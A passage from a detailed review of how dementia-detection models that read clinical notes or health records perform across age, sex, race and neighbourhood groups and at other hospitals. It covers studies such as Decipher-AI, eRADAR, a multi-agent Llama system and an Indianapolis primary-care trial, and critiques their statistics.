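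The AUC did not differ significantly between men and women or between racial and ethnic groups, but it was lower for patients under 75. Performance was also worse for patients from more disadvantaged neighbourhoods, identified with the Area Deprivation Index, a measure of socioeconomic conditions in small census areas.

A finding of no significant difference between subgroups does not show that the model performs equally well in them. The confidence interval for all 22,000 patients is about 0.01 either side of the estimate. For a subgroup of 2,200 with the same share of coded patients, it would be about three times as wide, so a test would usually find no significant difference between two such subgroups even if their true AUCs differed by 0.03. Equal AUCs measured against diagnosis codes can also hide undiagnosed cases that the model misses in one group, as in the example of the two clinics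 with different coding habits.

Magdamo and colleagues found that the drop in performance for patients from disadvantaged neighbourhoods was associated with fewer encounters with the health system, fewer outpatient visits and fewer notes containing words about cognition. This explanation is plausible, since a model that works from notes has less information when there are fewer of them. Wang and colleagues, also working at Mass General Brigham, found that among older patients with normal cognitive test scores, those in more deprived neighbourhoods were less likely to have a memory concern in their notes, even after adjustment for the number of notes. The shortage of information may therefore lie in what clinicians write as well as in how often they see the patient. However, the association doesn't show that sparse notes caused the gap. The reweighting that Pfohl and colleagues propose could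 test this by giving both kinds of neighbourhood the same distribution of visits and notes, but the abstract by Magdamo and colleagues doesn't describe this step.

The conference abstract provides good evidence that Decipher-AI performed worse for some groups than others at Mass General Brigham, and it identifies those groups. It doesn't give the size of either gap, the number of patients in each group or the share with a diagnosis code, so readers can't work out how many more patients the model would miss in a poor neighbourhood than in a rich one. Magdamo and colleagues propose combining AI-assisted chart review with standardised questionnaires in primary care, which would gather evidence about patients whose notes contain little information.

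### Younger patients

Decipher-AI's lower AUC under 75 could be partly due to how age contributes to the score. In the Australian data of Collyer and colleagues, a model that used only age had an AUC of 0.67. Age separates patients better in the band from 75 upwards, which spans more than twenty years, than in the band from 65 to 74, which spans ten. The younger band may also contain more people with early disease, whom note classifiers tend to miss.

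A much larger age gap appeared among US veterans. *Early Prediction of Alzheimer's Disease Leveraging Symptom Occurrences* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared 16,701 veterans who had Alzheimer's disease codes with 39,097 controls matched on age, sex and use of care. Its model counted how often 131 keywords, such as "concentration" and "speaking", occurred in the notes at each age, so "concentration" at 71 and "concentration" at 72 were separate inputs. A logistic regression using only notes from ten or more years before the diagnosis had an AUC of 0.997. For patients under 65, the AUC was 0.746.

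Li and colleagues attribute the gap partly to their own design. Only about 1% of their patients were under 65. Of the 8,751 combinations of keyword and age in the data, the team kept the 1,000 most frequent, which came mainly from the ages at which most of the veterans had notes. To identify a man ten years before a diagnosis at 62, the model would have to use words recorded by age 52, and few of those combinations would have made the list. Choosing the most frequent combinations separately within each age band might have narrowed the gap with little downside. Li and colleagues add that early-onset Alzheimer's disease often has different symptoms, which a list based mainly on older patients may not cover.

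The size of this gap is uncertain. The ten-year test set had 4,076 patients, so if 1% were under 65, the AUC of 0.746 was calculated from about 40 people, perhaps 11 of them with Alzheimer's disease. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.56 to 0.93. Even the top of that range is well below 0.997, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

The overall figure of 0.997 also depends heavily on who counted as a case, and it describes the veterans with the most secure diagnoses. Li and colleagues required a diagnosis from a dementia clinic, or at least two diagnoses with one from a specialist clinic. When they tried the model on 700 patients who had a single diagnosis or none from a specialist clinic, the F1 score (the harmonic mean of sensitivity and PPV) was 0.48, compared with 0.93 for cases with repeated diagnoses, again ten years ahead. Wrong labels may explain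 part of the drop. Li and colleagues inferred a high risk of misdiagnosis among patients with a single diagnosis from a dementia clinic, because 261 of the 279 they examined later had other diagnoses, such as Parkinson's disease or depression. They report no such check for the 700. The model may also work poorly for people who never reach a specialist, and the scores alone can't separate the two explanations.

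Age had the opposite effect in a model that uses no notes. *A Flexible-Horizon Clinical Decision Support Model for Dementia Early Detection* (Ez-zizi, Seelam and colleagues, 2026) describes a model intended for hospital memory services and trained on 47,017 people who attended Alzheimer's research centres in the United States. Its 20 inputs include age, blood pressure, Mini-Mental State Examination score, the number of animals named in a minute, and whether the person still manages bills. It finds the 100 most similar people in the training data and predicts the majority outcome among them. The AUC was 0.948 for people aged 45 to 65 and 0.913 for those over 65. Sensitivity was almost the same in both groups, but the model wrongly flagged about 12% of people without dementia in the younger group and 21% in the older one. A likely reason is that healthy people in their fifties do well on the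 cognitive tests, while many older people without dementia have slowed down or need help for other reasons.

Sensitivity dropped to 0.68 (interval 0.57 to 0.82) for people aged 18 to 44. Dementia is so rare at that age that the team had few cases for training or testing.

*AD-CARE* (Hou, Bi and colleagues, 2026) also compared age bands. Its system, which is unrelated to the veterans' model *CARE-AD*, uses a language model to plan an assessment, run tools on whatever brain scans, test scores and laboratory results are available, and write a report. It sorted 10,303 people from six cohorts into unimpaired, MCI or Alzheimer's disease with 84.9% accuracy. Across four age bands, from under 65 to 85 and over, the spread in accuracy, F1, sensitivity and specificity was 28% to 51% smaller than with general language models working without the tools. These reductions are relative, so halving a 20-percentage-point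 gap in sensitivity between the best and worst bands, for example, would still leave a 10-point gap.

### Women and men

Li and colleagues found little variation in accuracy by sex, but the veterans' health system treats mostly men, and only 488 of the 16,701 cases were women. If the ten-year test set had the same proportion, about 32 of its 1,112 cases were women. If the model found 28 of those 32, its sensitivity would be 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.72 to 0.95. *CARE-AD* has the same problem, with only 18 women among the 1,000 cases in its evaluation set. An audit needs about 290 people with dementia in each group to have an 80% chance of telling a sensitivity of 0.80 from one of 0.70. The veterans' results are therefore compatible with either equal performance or a substantial disadvantage for women.

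The research-centre data of Ez-zizi and colleagues include 20,200 men and 26,817 women, enough to show a pattern. The table also gives their results by race and the share of each group that had dementia at the first visit.

| Group | Dementia at first visit | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 31% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Men | 38% | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| White | 35% | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Black | 25% | 0.84 | 0.86 |
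| Asian | 28% | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 35% | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Other | 47% | 0.94 | 0.71 |

Among people with dementia, the model misses 15% of women and 11% of men. Among people without it, the model wrongly flags 14.9% of women and 25.7% of men. Which sex is worse off depends on whether a missed case or a needless referral does more harm. Ez-zizi and colleagues regard avoiding missed cases as the priority in a memory clinic.

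This difference barely showed in the geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity, which the team used to choose its model. The men's value was 0.955 times the women's, well inside the range of 0.80 to 1.25 that researchers often treat as fair, but the ratio of false positive rates was 1.73. Because the geometric mean combines both kinds of error, a group with more false positives and fewer missed cases can score almost the same as a group with the reverse.

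The difference in prevalence probably contributes. A larger share of the men had dementia, so a man's 100 nearest neighbours would include more people with dementia than those of a woman with similar answers, to the extent that the inputs reveal sex. Sex was not among the 20 inputs, but living with a partner was, and this raised a person's estimated risk. The AUC was also slightly lower for men (0.905 against 0.930), so changing the men's threshold could not by itself give both sexes the same sensitivity and specificity.

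### Race and neighbourhood

The model's false flags also partly follow dementia prevalence across racial groups. Compared with White patients, Black patients had a lower prevalence and fewer false flags, and the group labelled "Other" had a higher prevalence and more false flags. Asian patients were an exception, with a lower prevalence than White patients but more false flags. The model wrongly flagged about 25% of Asian patients without dementia, compared with 20% of White patients without it. The cognitive tests may be one reason, since timed animal naming is harder in a second language, but Ez-zizi and colleagues did not test this. The Asian group had 343 people with dementia at the first visit, and the interval for its specificity (0.73 to 0.78) lies below that for White patients.

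The people in these results volunteered or were referred by doctors to specialist research centres, and had about 15 years of education on average. One person could also be counted several times in the comparison, once for each follow-up visit. Ez-zizi and colleagues did not check calibration within groups, because the model's scores were not calibrated probabilities and some groups had too few cases. They call the audit exploratory and say it doesn't show that the model is equitable.

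Hou and colleagues also reported that the spread between Asian, Black and White people was 21% to 68% smaller, depending on the measure. Race and place are hard to separate here because two of the six cohorts came from Chinese hospitals whose patients belonged to a single racial group. Accuracy ranged from 80.4% to 98.8% between cohorts. A difference between Asian and White people may therefore partly reflect differences between hospitals in scanners, referral habits and share of advanced cases. Apparent equality can also mislead, since an easier cohort can mask weaker performance in one group. Hou and colleagues did not compare men with women, and they list education, language and socioeconomic status among the factors they left out.

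Among the dementia audits of models that read notes, only the audit of Decipher-AI includes results by neighbourhood. In *Assessing the Impact of Sociodemographic Factors on Artificial Intelligence Models*, Liu, Garg and colleagues (2026) found that models built on diagnosis codes generally had higher error rates for people of lower socioeconomic status.

### Other classifiers of clinical text

Audits of clinical text began outside dementia research. In *Hurtful Words* (2020), Haoran Zhang and colleagues pretrained a transformer on notes from MIMIC-III, a public set of records from a Boston hospital. They used its representations of the text in more than 50 prediction tasks, including detecting acute and chronic conditions, and compared several fairness measures between groups. Many of the gaps were statistically significant, and they often favoured the majority group by gender, language,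 ethnicity or type of insurance. When the model filled in blanks in sentences from real notes, its guesses also differed with the patient's stated group. The range of tasks suggests that unequal performance is common in models of this kind across diseases.

The choice of model can matter as much as the choice of patients. *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025) compared several text-based models that predicted patients' risk from the same notes in MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III. A graph-based model had the highest AUC for both sexes and for every racial group except Asian patients, for whom its AUC was 0.50, the same as guessing. A fine-tuned Llama model was less accurate for most groups, but its lowest AUC for any racial group was 0.564. A hospital that compared the two only on pooled scores could easily choose the graph-based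 model and miss its failure for Asian patients.

In *A comparative analysis of large language models versus traditional information extraction methods*, Thakkar, Silverman and colleagues (2025) compared two fine-tuned Llama models with BioMedICUS, an older rule-based system that looks up medical terms, on finding 14 symptoms in the notes of patients with acute or long COVID. On notes from Minnesota patients with long COVID, BioMedICUS had an average F1 of 0.70 for symptoms that a patient had, compared with 0.66 and 0.62 for the Llama models. BioMedICUS also generally performed better across race and gender, and the team concluded that both Llama models had difficulty with demographic fairness.

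The comparison by race and gender is modest evidence that newer language models are less fair than rules. It used only about 150 patients from Minnesota, because the national part of the test set had no demographic data. Based on their reported make-up, roughly 30 of these patients were Black, 10 Asian and 6 Hispanic. If a quarter of the patients had a given symptom, only two or three Asian patients would have it, and missing one would cut sensitivity for that group by a third or more. The human annotators also agreed only moderately well, with a kappa of 0.68.

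Very small groups also limit *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients*, a study of models that classify symptoms in the notes of people with an implanted nerve stimulator. The largest model (70 billion parameters) had a precision of 0.95 for both men and women. The smallest (3 billion) had an F1 of 0.89 for Black patients and 0.83 for Asian patients. These results fit the idea that larger models perform more evenly across groups, but a second test set contained two Black patients and one Asian patient, and the researchers describe the whole analysis as exploratory.

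A gap in a classifier's performance between the sexes can accompany differences in their notes. *A Data-Centric Approach to Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias* (2025) examines a classifier that detects anxiety from children's notes. Its performance differed by sex even though the researchers had balanced the data so that exactly half of each sex had anxiety, so prevalence could not explain the gap. Boys' combined notes were on average about 540 words longer than girls'. The extra text could have helped the model or diluted the relevant sentences, and the same uncertainty applies to dementia models that split long records into passages.

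Some audits hold the clinical facts fixed and change only the patient's stated identity. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* tested three large language models on 286 diagnostic cases, each presented under eight combinations of race and sex, and collected 123,552 responses. The researchers had removed 44 cases of diseases whose frequency differs markedly between the sexes, so the identity label should not have changed the right answer. When the models received text alone, GPT-5 was right in 80.5% to 82.3% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 53.3% to 56.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 53.1% to 57.8%. These ranges cover every combination of identity and prompting method, so the label changed accuracy by a few percentage points at most.

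Swapping demographic labels isolates one cause of unequal errors, the model's response to words like "Black" or "female". It can't detect the kind of gap found in Decipher-AI, because every version of a case contains the same amount of clinical detail, whereas real patients' records differ between neighbourhoods. A dementia model could therefore pass this test and still perform poorly for patients who rarely see a doctor.

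### Comparing the results

The table sets out the dementia audits by trait. A dash means that the main results include no comparison on that trait.

| Audit | Main inputs | Age | Sex | Race | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magdamo and colleagues | Notes and structured data | Lower AUC under 75 | No significant difference | No significant difference | Worse in deprived areas |
| Li and colleagues | Keyword counts from notes | Much lower AUC under 65 | Little difference, few women | Little difference | – |
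| Ez-zizi and colleagues | Cognitive tests and examination findings | Best at 45 to 65 | More false flags for men | More false flags for Asian than White patients | – |
| Hou and colleagues | Scans, tests and laboratory results | Smaller spread than other models | – | Smaller spread than other models | – |

The age results differ by the type of data each model uses. Both models that depend on clinicians' notes did worse for younger patients, while the model that uses test scores did better for people aged 45 to 65 than for older ones. One explanation is that doctors don't expect dementia in a 60-year-old and so write less about memory, whereas a cognitive test yields the same kind of evidence at any age. Two note-based audits, one with very few younger patients, are not enough to establish this.

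Magdamo and colleagues compared AUCs between the sexes, while the imbalance that Ez-zizi and colleagues found appears mainly at the threshold where the model issues a flag. Equal AUCs do not rule out such an imbalance in Decipher-AI, and checking for one would require sensitivity, specificity and calibration for each sex. The finding of no racial difference in Decipher-AI has the same limitation. There is least evidence on neighbourhood, though it may be the trait of most concern for a model that reads notes, because access to care affects how much text there is to read.

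Even a precise audit of a finished model can't show why its performance differs between groups. Decipher-AI may score lower in deprived areas because the notes there contain too little detail, because the codes miss more of the true cases, or because more of the patients have mild disease. Telling these explanations apart requires better labels, or experiments that change either the notes or the training data while holding the other fixed.

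An audit that makes many comparisons can also find differences that are due to chance. If a model performs equally well for every group and a team tests ten independent differences at the usual 5% level, there is a 40% probability that at least one will appear significant. Auditing one trait at a time can hide a problem that affects a combination of traits, such as women under 75 in poor neighbourhoods, but splitting the sample further leaves fewer cases in each group.

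Results from one health system may not hold in another, and checking whether they do requires testing the model on the other system's patients. At Mass General Brigham, the neighbourhood gap was associated with fewer visits and fewer notes about cognition, which depend partly on how that system schedules and follows up its patients. The gap could disappear where people from poorer areas see their doctors as often as everyone else, or grow where they mostly attend emergency departments. The model's equal performance for men and women in Boston might not hold in a hospital whose doctors write about them differently.

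## Tests at other hospitals and in other care settings

An external test evaluates a model on patients from a health system that supplied none of its training data. The patients, the doctors' wording and the coding habits may differ from those in the training data, so the test can expose faults that testing on a random split of one hospital's records would miss. Few teams that build dementia models from clinical notes have run an external test.

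### Two hospitals in Boston

*Automated phenotyping of mild cognitive impairment and Alzheimer's disease and related dementias* (Wei, Buss and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results of the chart-review study introduced earlier. The team sampled 3,626 outpatients aged 50 or over from Massachusetts General Hospital and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, of whom about 30% had MCI or dementia. One neurologist labelled the patients at both hospitals, so the reference label means the same thing at each. The team's logistic regression used TF-IDF weights of single words, along with two- and three-word phrases, diagnosis codes and dementia drugs.

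For patients who had a dementia code or drug, the team used only notes written after the code or drug first appeared. Many of those notes probably mention the diagnosis, so for these patients the task was to identify a diagnosis a clinician had already made. The team also discarded notes of fewer than 500 words, which would exclude, for example, a short telephone message about missed bills.

| Trained at | Tested at | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
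|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts General | Beth Israel | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Beth Israel | Massachusetts General | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Both | Beth Israel | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Both | Massachusetts General | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Models trained at one hospital worked well at the other. The one trained at Massachusetts General had an AUC of 0.99 on that hospital's patients and 0.95 on Beth Israel's. The test hospital affected performance more than the training hospital did, since every model did better at Massachusetts General. The study's abstract gives the figures in the bottom row, which are for Massachusetts General, the easier of the two hospitals.

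The last two rows show the difference between the hospitals most clearly, because the training data came from both. Among people without the condition, the model wrongly flagged 14% at Beth Israel and 4% at Massachusetts General. In a practice of 1,000 patients, 100 of them with the condition, the Beth Israel error rates would produce 85 correct flags and 126 false ones, so 40% of flags would be correct. The Massachusetts General rates would produce 91 correct flags and 36 false ones, so 72% would be correct.

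The PPVs in the table show little of this difference, because the test sets had different shares of cases. The odds of the condition in a test set equal the odds implied by the PPV, divided by sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity). For the model trained at Massachusetts General and tested at Beth Israel, these odds are 3.8 ÷ 11, a prevalence of about 25%. For the model trained on data from both hospitals and tested at Beth Israel, the prevalence is about 43%. The corresponding figures at Massachusetts General are about 31% and 51%. Some tests may have counted patients and others visits. About 30% of the patients had the condition, but by the team's counts for each sampling group, those patients made about 48% of the visits, because 121 people with both a code and a drug made 1,643 visits.

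These differences may also explain why the AUC at Beth Israel fell from 0.95 to 0.92 when the hospital's own notes were added to the training data, even though local examples would normally help. If the test sets differed, the drop doesn't measure the effect of the added notes.

Wei and colleagues suggest that the models did worse at Beth Israel because it had more ambiguous cases. They say the models may also have overfitted to one hospital's documentation style. Overfitting can't be the whole explanation, because the model trained on data from both hospitals still did worse at Beth Israel. The team couldn't test the first explanation by comparing patients with similar severity at the two hospitals, because the labels don't record severity.

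Most of the model's accuracy came from the notes. With data from both hospitals pooled, the AUC was 0.94 for notes alone, 0.54 for codes alone and 0.56 for drugs alone. Codes and drugs look weaker here than they would elsewhere because the team deliberately included many patients whose codes and drugs disagreed. After the word "dementia", the most influential features were drug names such as donepezil and terms such as "cognitive impairment" and "MCI". Doctors at any American hospital use these words, which probably helped the models work across hospitals. Finding undiagnosed patients would be a harder test, because the clues are indirect and their wording varies more.

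Wei and colleagues reviewed the classifier's errors by hand. Most missed cases came from notes by specialists in other fields, such as nephrology and gynaecology, who wrote little about cognition. A patient whose record is mostly kidney-clinic letters is therefore more likely to be missed than one with equally severe dementia who sees a neurologist. Most false alarms came from notes on memory loss or cognitive decline with other causes, such as depression or anxiety. Wei and colleagues don't give counts, so the size of either problem is unknown.

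The team found an accuracy of 0.94 for patients who had both a code and a drug, and 0.81 for those with a code but no drug. In the second group sensitivity was 0.96, so nearly all the errors were false positives. The neurologist had found no MCI or dementia in 89 of those 214 patients, and the model seems to have given their codes too much weight.

The study reports no results by age, sex or race, although its sample was large enough for some. It included 1,922 women and 1,704 men. If the condition was about equally common in both sexes, there were more than 500 cases in each, well above the about 290 needed for such an audit. The 580 Black patients would have allowed a rougher comparison, but the 55 Asian patients were too few.

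### Checking the estimate for ordinary patients

Because the sample contained far more cases than an ordinary clinic would, Wei and colleagues also estimated the model's error rate for patients picked at random. They measured the error rate in four groups defined by codes and drugs, then drew 500 random patients from each of the two hospitals to find each group's share of the population. They weighted the error rates by these shares, which is a sound method, and got an overall error rate of 0.12%, or an accuracy of 99.88%.

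The printed shares can't be right, however.

| Group | Error rate | Printed share | Share if the other 990 patients had neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and drug | 6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Drug only | 10% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Code only | 19% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Neither | 7% | 0.2% | 99.2% |
| Overall error | | 0.12% | 7.0% |

Every patient belongs to one of the four groups, so the groups' shares should add up to 100%. They add up to 1%, or 10 patients out of 1,000. The other 990 almost certainly had neither a code nor a drug, and counting them in that group raises the overall error to about 7%. Even without that assumption, the overall error can't be lower than 6%, because the groups' error rates range from 6% to 19%. On the study's own figures, accuracy for ordinary patients is therefore about 93%.

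An error rate of 7% means about 70 wrong answers per 1,000 patients. If 5% of those patients had MCI or dementia, a program that flagged nobody would make only 50 errors, but it would miss every case. The 7% is also approximate because it comes from a sample in which 19% of the patients with neither a code nor a drug had the condition. Ordinary patients without codes probably have it less often, so false alarms would make up more of the errors. To know what to expect, a health system would need the sensitivity and specificity for ordinary patients without codes at each hospital.

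### A fall in sensitivity within one hospital group

A model can also lose accuracy within its own hospital group. In January 2026, Jiazi Tian and colleagues at Mass General Brigham published a system in *npj Digital Medicine* that uses Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, to look for cognitive concerns in patients' notes. It consists of five agents, each with its own instructions. One decides whether a patient's notes show a concern. Two others analyze the missed cases and the false alarms, and the remaining two use those findings to improve the first agent's instructions. The cycle repeats until the system reaches a target or stops improving.

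The team used more than 3,300 notes from 200 patients, all from one registry that clinicians had already reviewed. According to Live Science's *Can AI detect cognitive decline better than a doctor?*, half of the records in the first set showed a cognitive concern, and the agents used that set to revise their instruction. The second set, which the system had not seen, was meant to resemble ordinary care, and about a third of its records showed a concern.

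| | Balanced set, used for tuning | Validation set |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a concern | 50% | 33% |
| Sensitivity | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Specificity | about 0.95 (calculated) | 0.98 |
| F1 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| F1 with instructions refined by experts | 0.87 | 0.81 |

Mass General Brigham's *Autonomous AI Agents Developed to Detect Early Signs of Cognitive Decline* reports the sensitivities and the validation specificity, and HealthDay's *AI model can screen for cognitive impairment from clinical notes* (2026) reports the F1 scores. The specificity on the balanced set is calculated from the F1 score and sensitivity on that set.

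In CLAI's *Building a Digital Clinical Team* (2026), the research group behind the system attributes the fall in sensitivity to "prevalence shift". But sensitivity depends only on people who have the condition, so a change in prevalence alone can't lower it. The system reads each patient's notes separately, so its answer for one patient doesn't depend on who else is in the set. (A rule that flags a fixed share of patients, such as the top 10%, is different, because there the cases compete for places.)

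If sensitivity and specificity had stayed at 0.91 and 0.95, moving from 50% to 33% prevalence would have lowered the PPV from about 95% to 90% and the F1 from 0.93 to about 0.91. The F1 actually fell to 0.74, so the change in prevalence alone can't explain the drop.

One likely cause is that the agents had tuned themselves on the balanced set, so the 0.91 was measured on records they had already learned from. The comparison with human experts supports this, since F1 dropped by 0.19 between the two sets for the agents' version but by 0.06 for the expert-refined version. The agents' version scored higher than the experts' on the first set but lower on the second.

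The second set may also have contained subtler cases, which are harder to detect (the spectrum effect). The published summaries don't describe how severe the patients' problems were in either set, so this is only a possibility.

A third cause is a mismatch between the label and the text. *Study: AI can flag cognitive decline in clinical notes nearly on par with humans*, from Fierce Healthcare, reports that the human reviewers could see the complete medical record, while the system had only the notes. The system did badly when a concern appeared in a list of problems with no description. An expert re-examined the 16 cases the system had missed in the second set and judged its answer clinically appropriate in seven.

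Those seven cases explain only part of the fall. Sixteen missed cases at a sensitivity of 0.62 imply about 42 positive cases, of which the system found 26. Removing the seven from the positives raises the sensitivity to 26 out of 35, or 0.74, still well below 0.91. This correction favours the system, because the expert re-read only the records on which the system and the reviewers had disagreed. Some of the records on which they agreed may also have been labelled wrongly.

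CLAI proposes adjusting the threshold, recalibrating for prevalence and training the system with a heavier penalty for missed cases. A lower threshold could recover some of the missed cases, but not those where the notes record no concern. The specificity of 0.98 leaves room for more false alarms.

The study had about 42 positive cases, too few to compare men with women or younger patients with older ones. Both sets came from the same hospitals and years, so it also isn't an external test. Karin Verspoor, a health technology researcher who was not involved, told Live Science that the accuracy might not carry over to places with different documentation practices. Hossein Estiri, who led the work, told Fierce Healthcare that each health system would need to adapt the tool to its own patients.

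### From Medicare patients to a memory clinic

Leng and colleagues tested GPT-4o in two care settings within Mass General Brigham. The first group came from patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. The weighted kappa of 0.95 quoted earlier covers 814 of the 1,002 patients, because the team left out those whose stage was borderline or unknown. When they included the borderline patients and used five categories, the kappa was 0.91. GPT-4o recognised 260 of the 286 patients with MCI or dementia as impaired, and 58 of the 260 had no dementia-related code.

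The second group consisted of 769 patients at a memory clinic. GPT-4o assigned each patient a Clinical Dementia Rating, a score from 0 (no impairment) to 3 (severe dementia) that covers memory, orientation, judgement and daily life. The kappa was 0.79, 0.80 or 0.83, depending on the prompt. GPT-4o tended to rate patients as more impaired than their clinicians had.

| | Medicare patients | Memory clinic |
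|---|---|---|
| Share without impairment | 65% | 5% |
| Text | Notes from up to three years | Latest clinic note |
| Possible answers | 3 stages | 5 scores |
| Reference label | Physician's review of the chart | Clinician's own rating |

The lower kappa can't be attributed to the change of care setting, because the patients, text, task and reference label also changed. A five-point score has more possible wrong answers than a choice of three stages. Some clinicians gave an overall impression instead of applying the formal scoring rules, which would cause disagreement even if GPT-4o read the notes perfectly. But a memory specialist's note describes cognition in detail, which should make the task easier. A cleaner comparison would have GPT-4o assign the same three stages in both settings, with the same physicians supplying the labels.

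Neither group represents ordinary practice. The memory clinic had only 38 patients with a score of 0, too few to show how often GPT-4o would wrongly flag people who are well. About a third of the Medicare group had a dementia-related code and another third had seen a specialist. Their notes are probably more detailed than most, and Leng and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the results.

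The team compared men and women in the Medicare group and found no significant difference, but only 74 men and 150 women had dementia, so the test could easily have missed a real gap. Race is even harder to study with these data because the Medicare group was 93% White and included seven Black patients and one Asian patient with dementia, while the clinic's data had no recorded race for 60% of patients.

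### Different words for the same symptom

Doctors at different hospitals may describe the same symptom differently, even when their patients are similar. One doctor writes "memory loss", another "forgetful" and a third "MCI". A word-count model trained on the first doctor's notes gives weight to "memory loss" and none to "forgetful", so it can miss a patient of the second doctor with the same symptoms.

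Hane, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Onset of Dementia Using Clinical Notes and Machine Learning*, tried to solve this problem using notes from more than 50 large US health systems. The team did not see the notes, only dated terms that software had extracted from them, each marked as present, denied and so on. They kept the terms marked as present. There were 29,528 different terms, including many abbreviations and alternative names for the same thing.

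The team used fastText, a program that learns a list of numbers for each term from the terms that occur near it. Terms that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers, so "htn" should end up close to "hypertension" without a hand-made dictionary. The team then sorted about 11,000 terms into 1,106 groups and counted the days on which any term from a group appeared in a patient's record. One group contained "memory loss", "forgetful", "MCI" and "Lewy body dementia". The last of these is a specific disease, so the grouping loses some detail.

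Adding the notes to a model built on codes, prescriptions and procedures raised the AUC from 0.85 to 0.94 and sensitivity from 0.45 to 0.68 when the data ran up to the first recorded diagnosis. The two most influential inputs were the group for dementia and Alzheimer's disease and the group for memory loss, which suggests that the grouping helped. The gain was much smaller when the model had to predict further ahead. The notes raised the AUC from 0.67 to 0.70 three years before diagnosis and didn't help eight years before. The large gain near diagnosis may come partly from doctors writing "dementia" in a note before anyone entered the code.

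Hane and colleagues pooled the health systems and did not set any aside for testing. Their results show that one model can use notes from many hospitals, but not how it would perform at a hospital whose wording was absent from the training data. The team could test this by training on all but one system, testing on the one left out, and repeating this for each system. The range of results would also show whether the model fails at one hospital despite a good average.

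Two of the team's choices affect fairness. They set a separate threshold for each age group so that the number of people flagged matched the number of cases expected at that age. This prevents older patients from filling the whole list, as they did with the invented age-only score, but the main results don't include accuracy by age. The team also required each patient to have notes on two dates at least 31 days apart, and only 68 of the 1,038 patients who entered the study through a brain scan and a confirming diagnosis met this rule. The reported accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well the method works for people who seldom see a doctor, the group for whom Decipher-AI seemed to have too little text.

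### A score that uses no notes

Structured data avoid differences in wording, because a code or a blood pressure reading has much the same form everywhere. eRADAR, the score tested in the trial of "brain health" visits, uses vital signs, diagnoses, drugs and visits from the previous two years. *External Validation of the eRADAR Risk Score for Detecting Undiagnosed Dementia* (2022) tested the score on people aged 65 or over with no recorded dementia in two health systems, by checking who received a dementia diagnosis within 12 months.

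| | Kaiser Permanente Washington | University of California, San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 129,315 | 13,444 |
| New diagnoses per 1,000 people per year | 11.1 | 4.6 |
| AUC (95% interval) | 0.84 (0.84–0.85) | 0.79 (0.76–0.82) |
| Sensitivity, flagging the top 10% | 54% (53–56%) | 44% (38–51%) |

The score ranked patients fairly well in both places, but in San Francisco it flagged fewer of the patients who were later diagnosed. Flagged patients there were also less likely to be diagnosed. If the score flagged 100 of 1,000 people, about six of those flagged would be diagnosed within the year at Kaiser, compared with about two in San Francisco.

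Diagnosis rates may have differed because the San Francisco patients were healthier, their doctors were less likely to diagnose dementia, or they received the diagnosis at another hospital. Kaiser is an insurer as well as a provider, so it probably had more complete information about care elsewhere, and the researchers note that the two systems differed in the outside data available. If San Francisco's doctors missed more cases, some of the score's apparent false positives could be patients who did have dementia.

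The score performed similarly across racial and ethnic groups, although small samples made some estimates imprecise. San Francisco had only 216 new diagnoses in total. The score's performance also stayed stable when American hospitals switched from the ninth to the tenth version of the ICD, a change that replaced the codes it depends on.

eRADAR's AUCs are lower than those from the two Boston hospitals, but the tasks are different. eRADAR had to find people with unrecorded dementia, while many of the Boston patients already had a diagnosis in their notes. The AUCs therefore don't show that a model using notes would be better than eRADAR at finding unrecorded dementia. To test that, researchers would need to run both on the same undiagnosed patients.

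### A randomised trial in primary care

All of these tests used existing records. A prospective test applies a model to patients as they come in for care and follows what happens to them. At least one detector that uses notes has been tested this way in primary care, and on its own it did not lead to more diagnoses.

Dublin, Barnes and Ling (2024), in *Increasing Dementia Detection in Health Care Systems*, describe three trials of low-cost ways to find dementia in ordinary care. One uses eRADAR, another uses brief cognitive tests that patients take by themselves, and the third uses the Passive Digital Marker, a model developed in Indiana. Its developers trained it on diagnoses, prescriptions and medical notes, and its inputs include age, sex and race (Kleiman, Plewes and colleagues, 2022, *Digital detection of dementia (D3)*). Its accuracy was 80% for dementia one year ahead and 77% for three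 years ahead. Geisinger, a health system in Pennsylvania, later tested it on its own patients. Borfitz (2023), in *Pragmatic Trials Testing ‘Passive Digital Marker’ For Detecting Dementia*, reports that it performed about as well there or slightly better, but gives no figures.

*Digital Detection of Dementia in Primary Care* (Boustani, Ben Miled and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, which ran at nine clinics in low-income neighbourhoods of Indianapolis. The 5,325 patients were 65 or older, had no recorded dementia or MCI, and were 55% Black and 62% female. The team randomly assigned three clinics to usual care and three to the marker, which sent the doctor a message when a patient's risk exceeded 59%. The other three used the marker and invited patients to answer a ten-question survey about memory and daily life through an online portal. *Zero-cost, AI-driven digital detection identifies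 Alzheimer's and related dementias* (Regenstrief Institute, 2025), an announcement by the marker's developers, says the marker uses natural language processing on the health record, so the version in the clinics seems to have used notes.

| Clinics | Patients | New diagnosis within 12 months | Diagnostic assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 1,724 | 12.4% | 29.0% |
| Marker alone | 1,300 | 10.3% | 27.8% |
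| Marker and survey | 2,301 | 15.4% | 36.7% |

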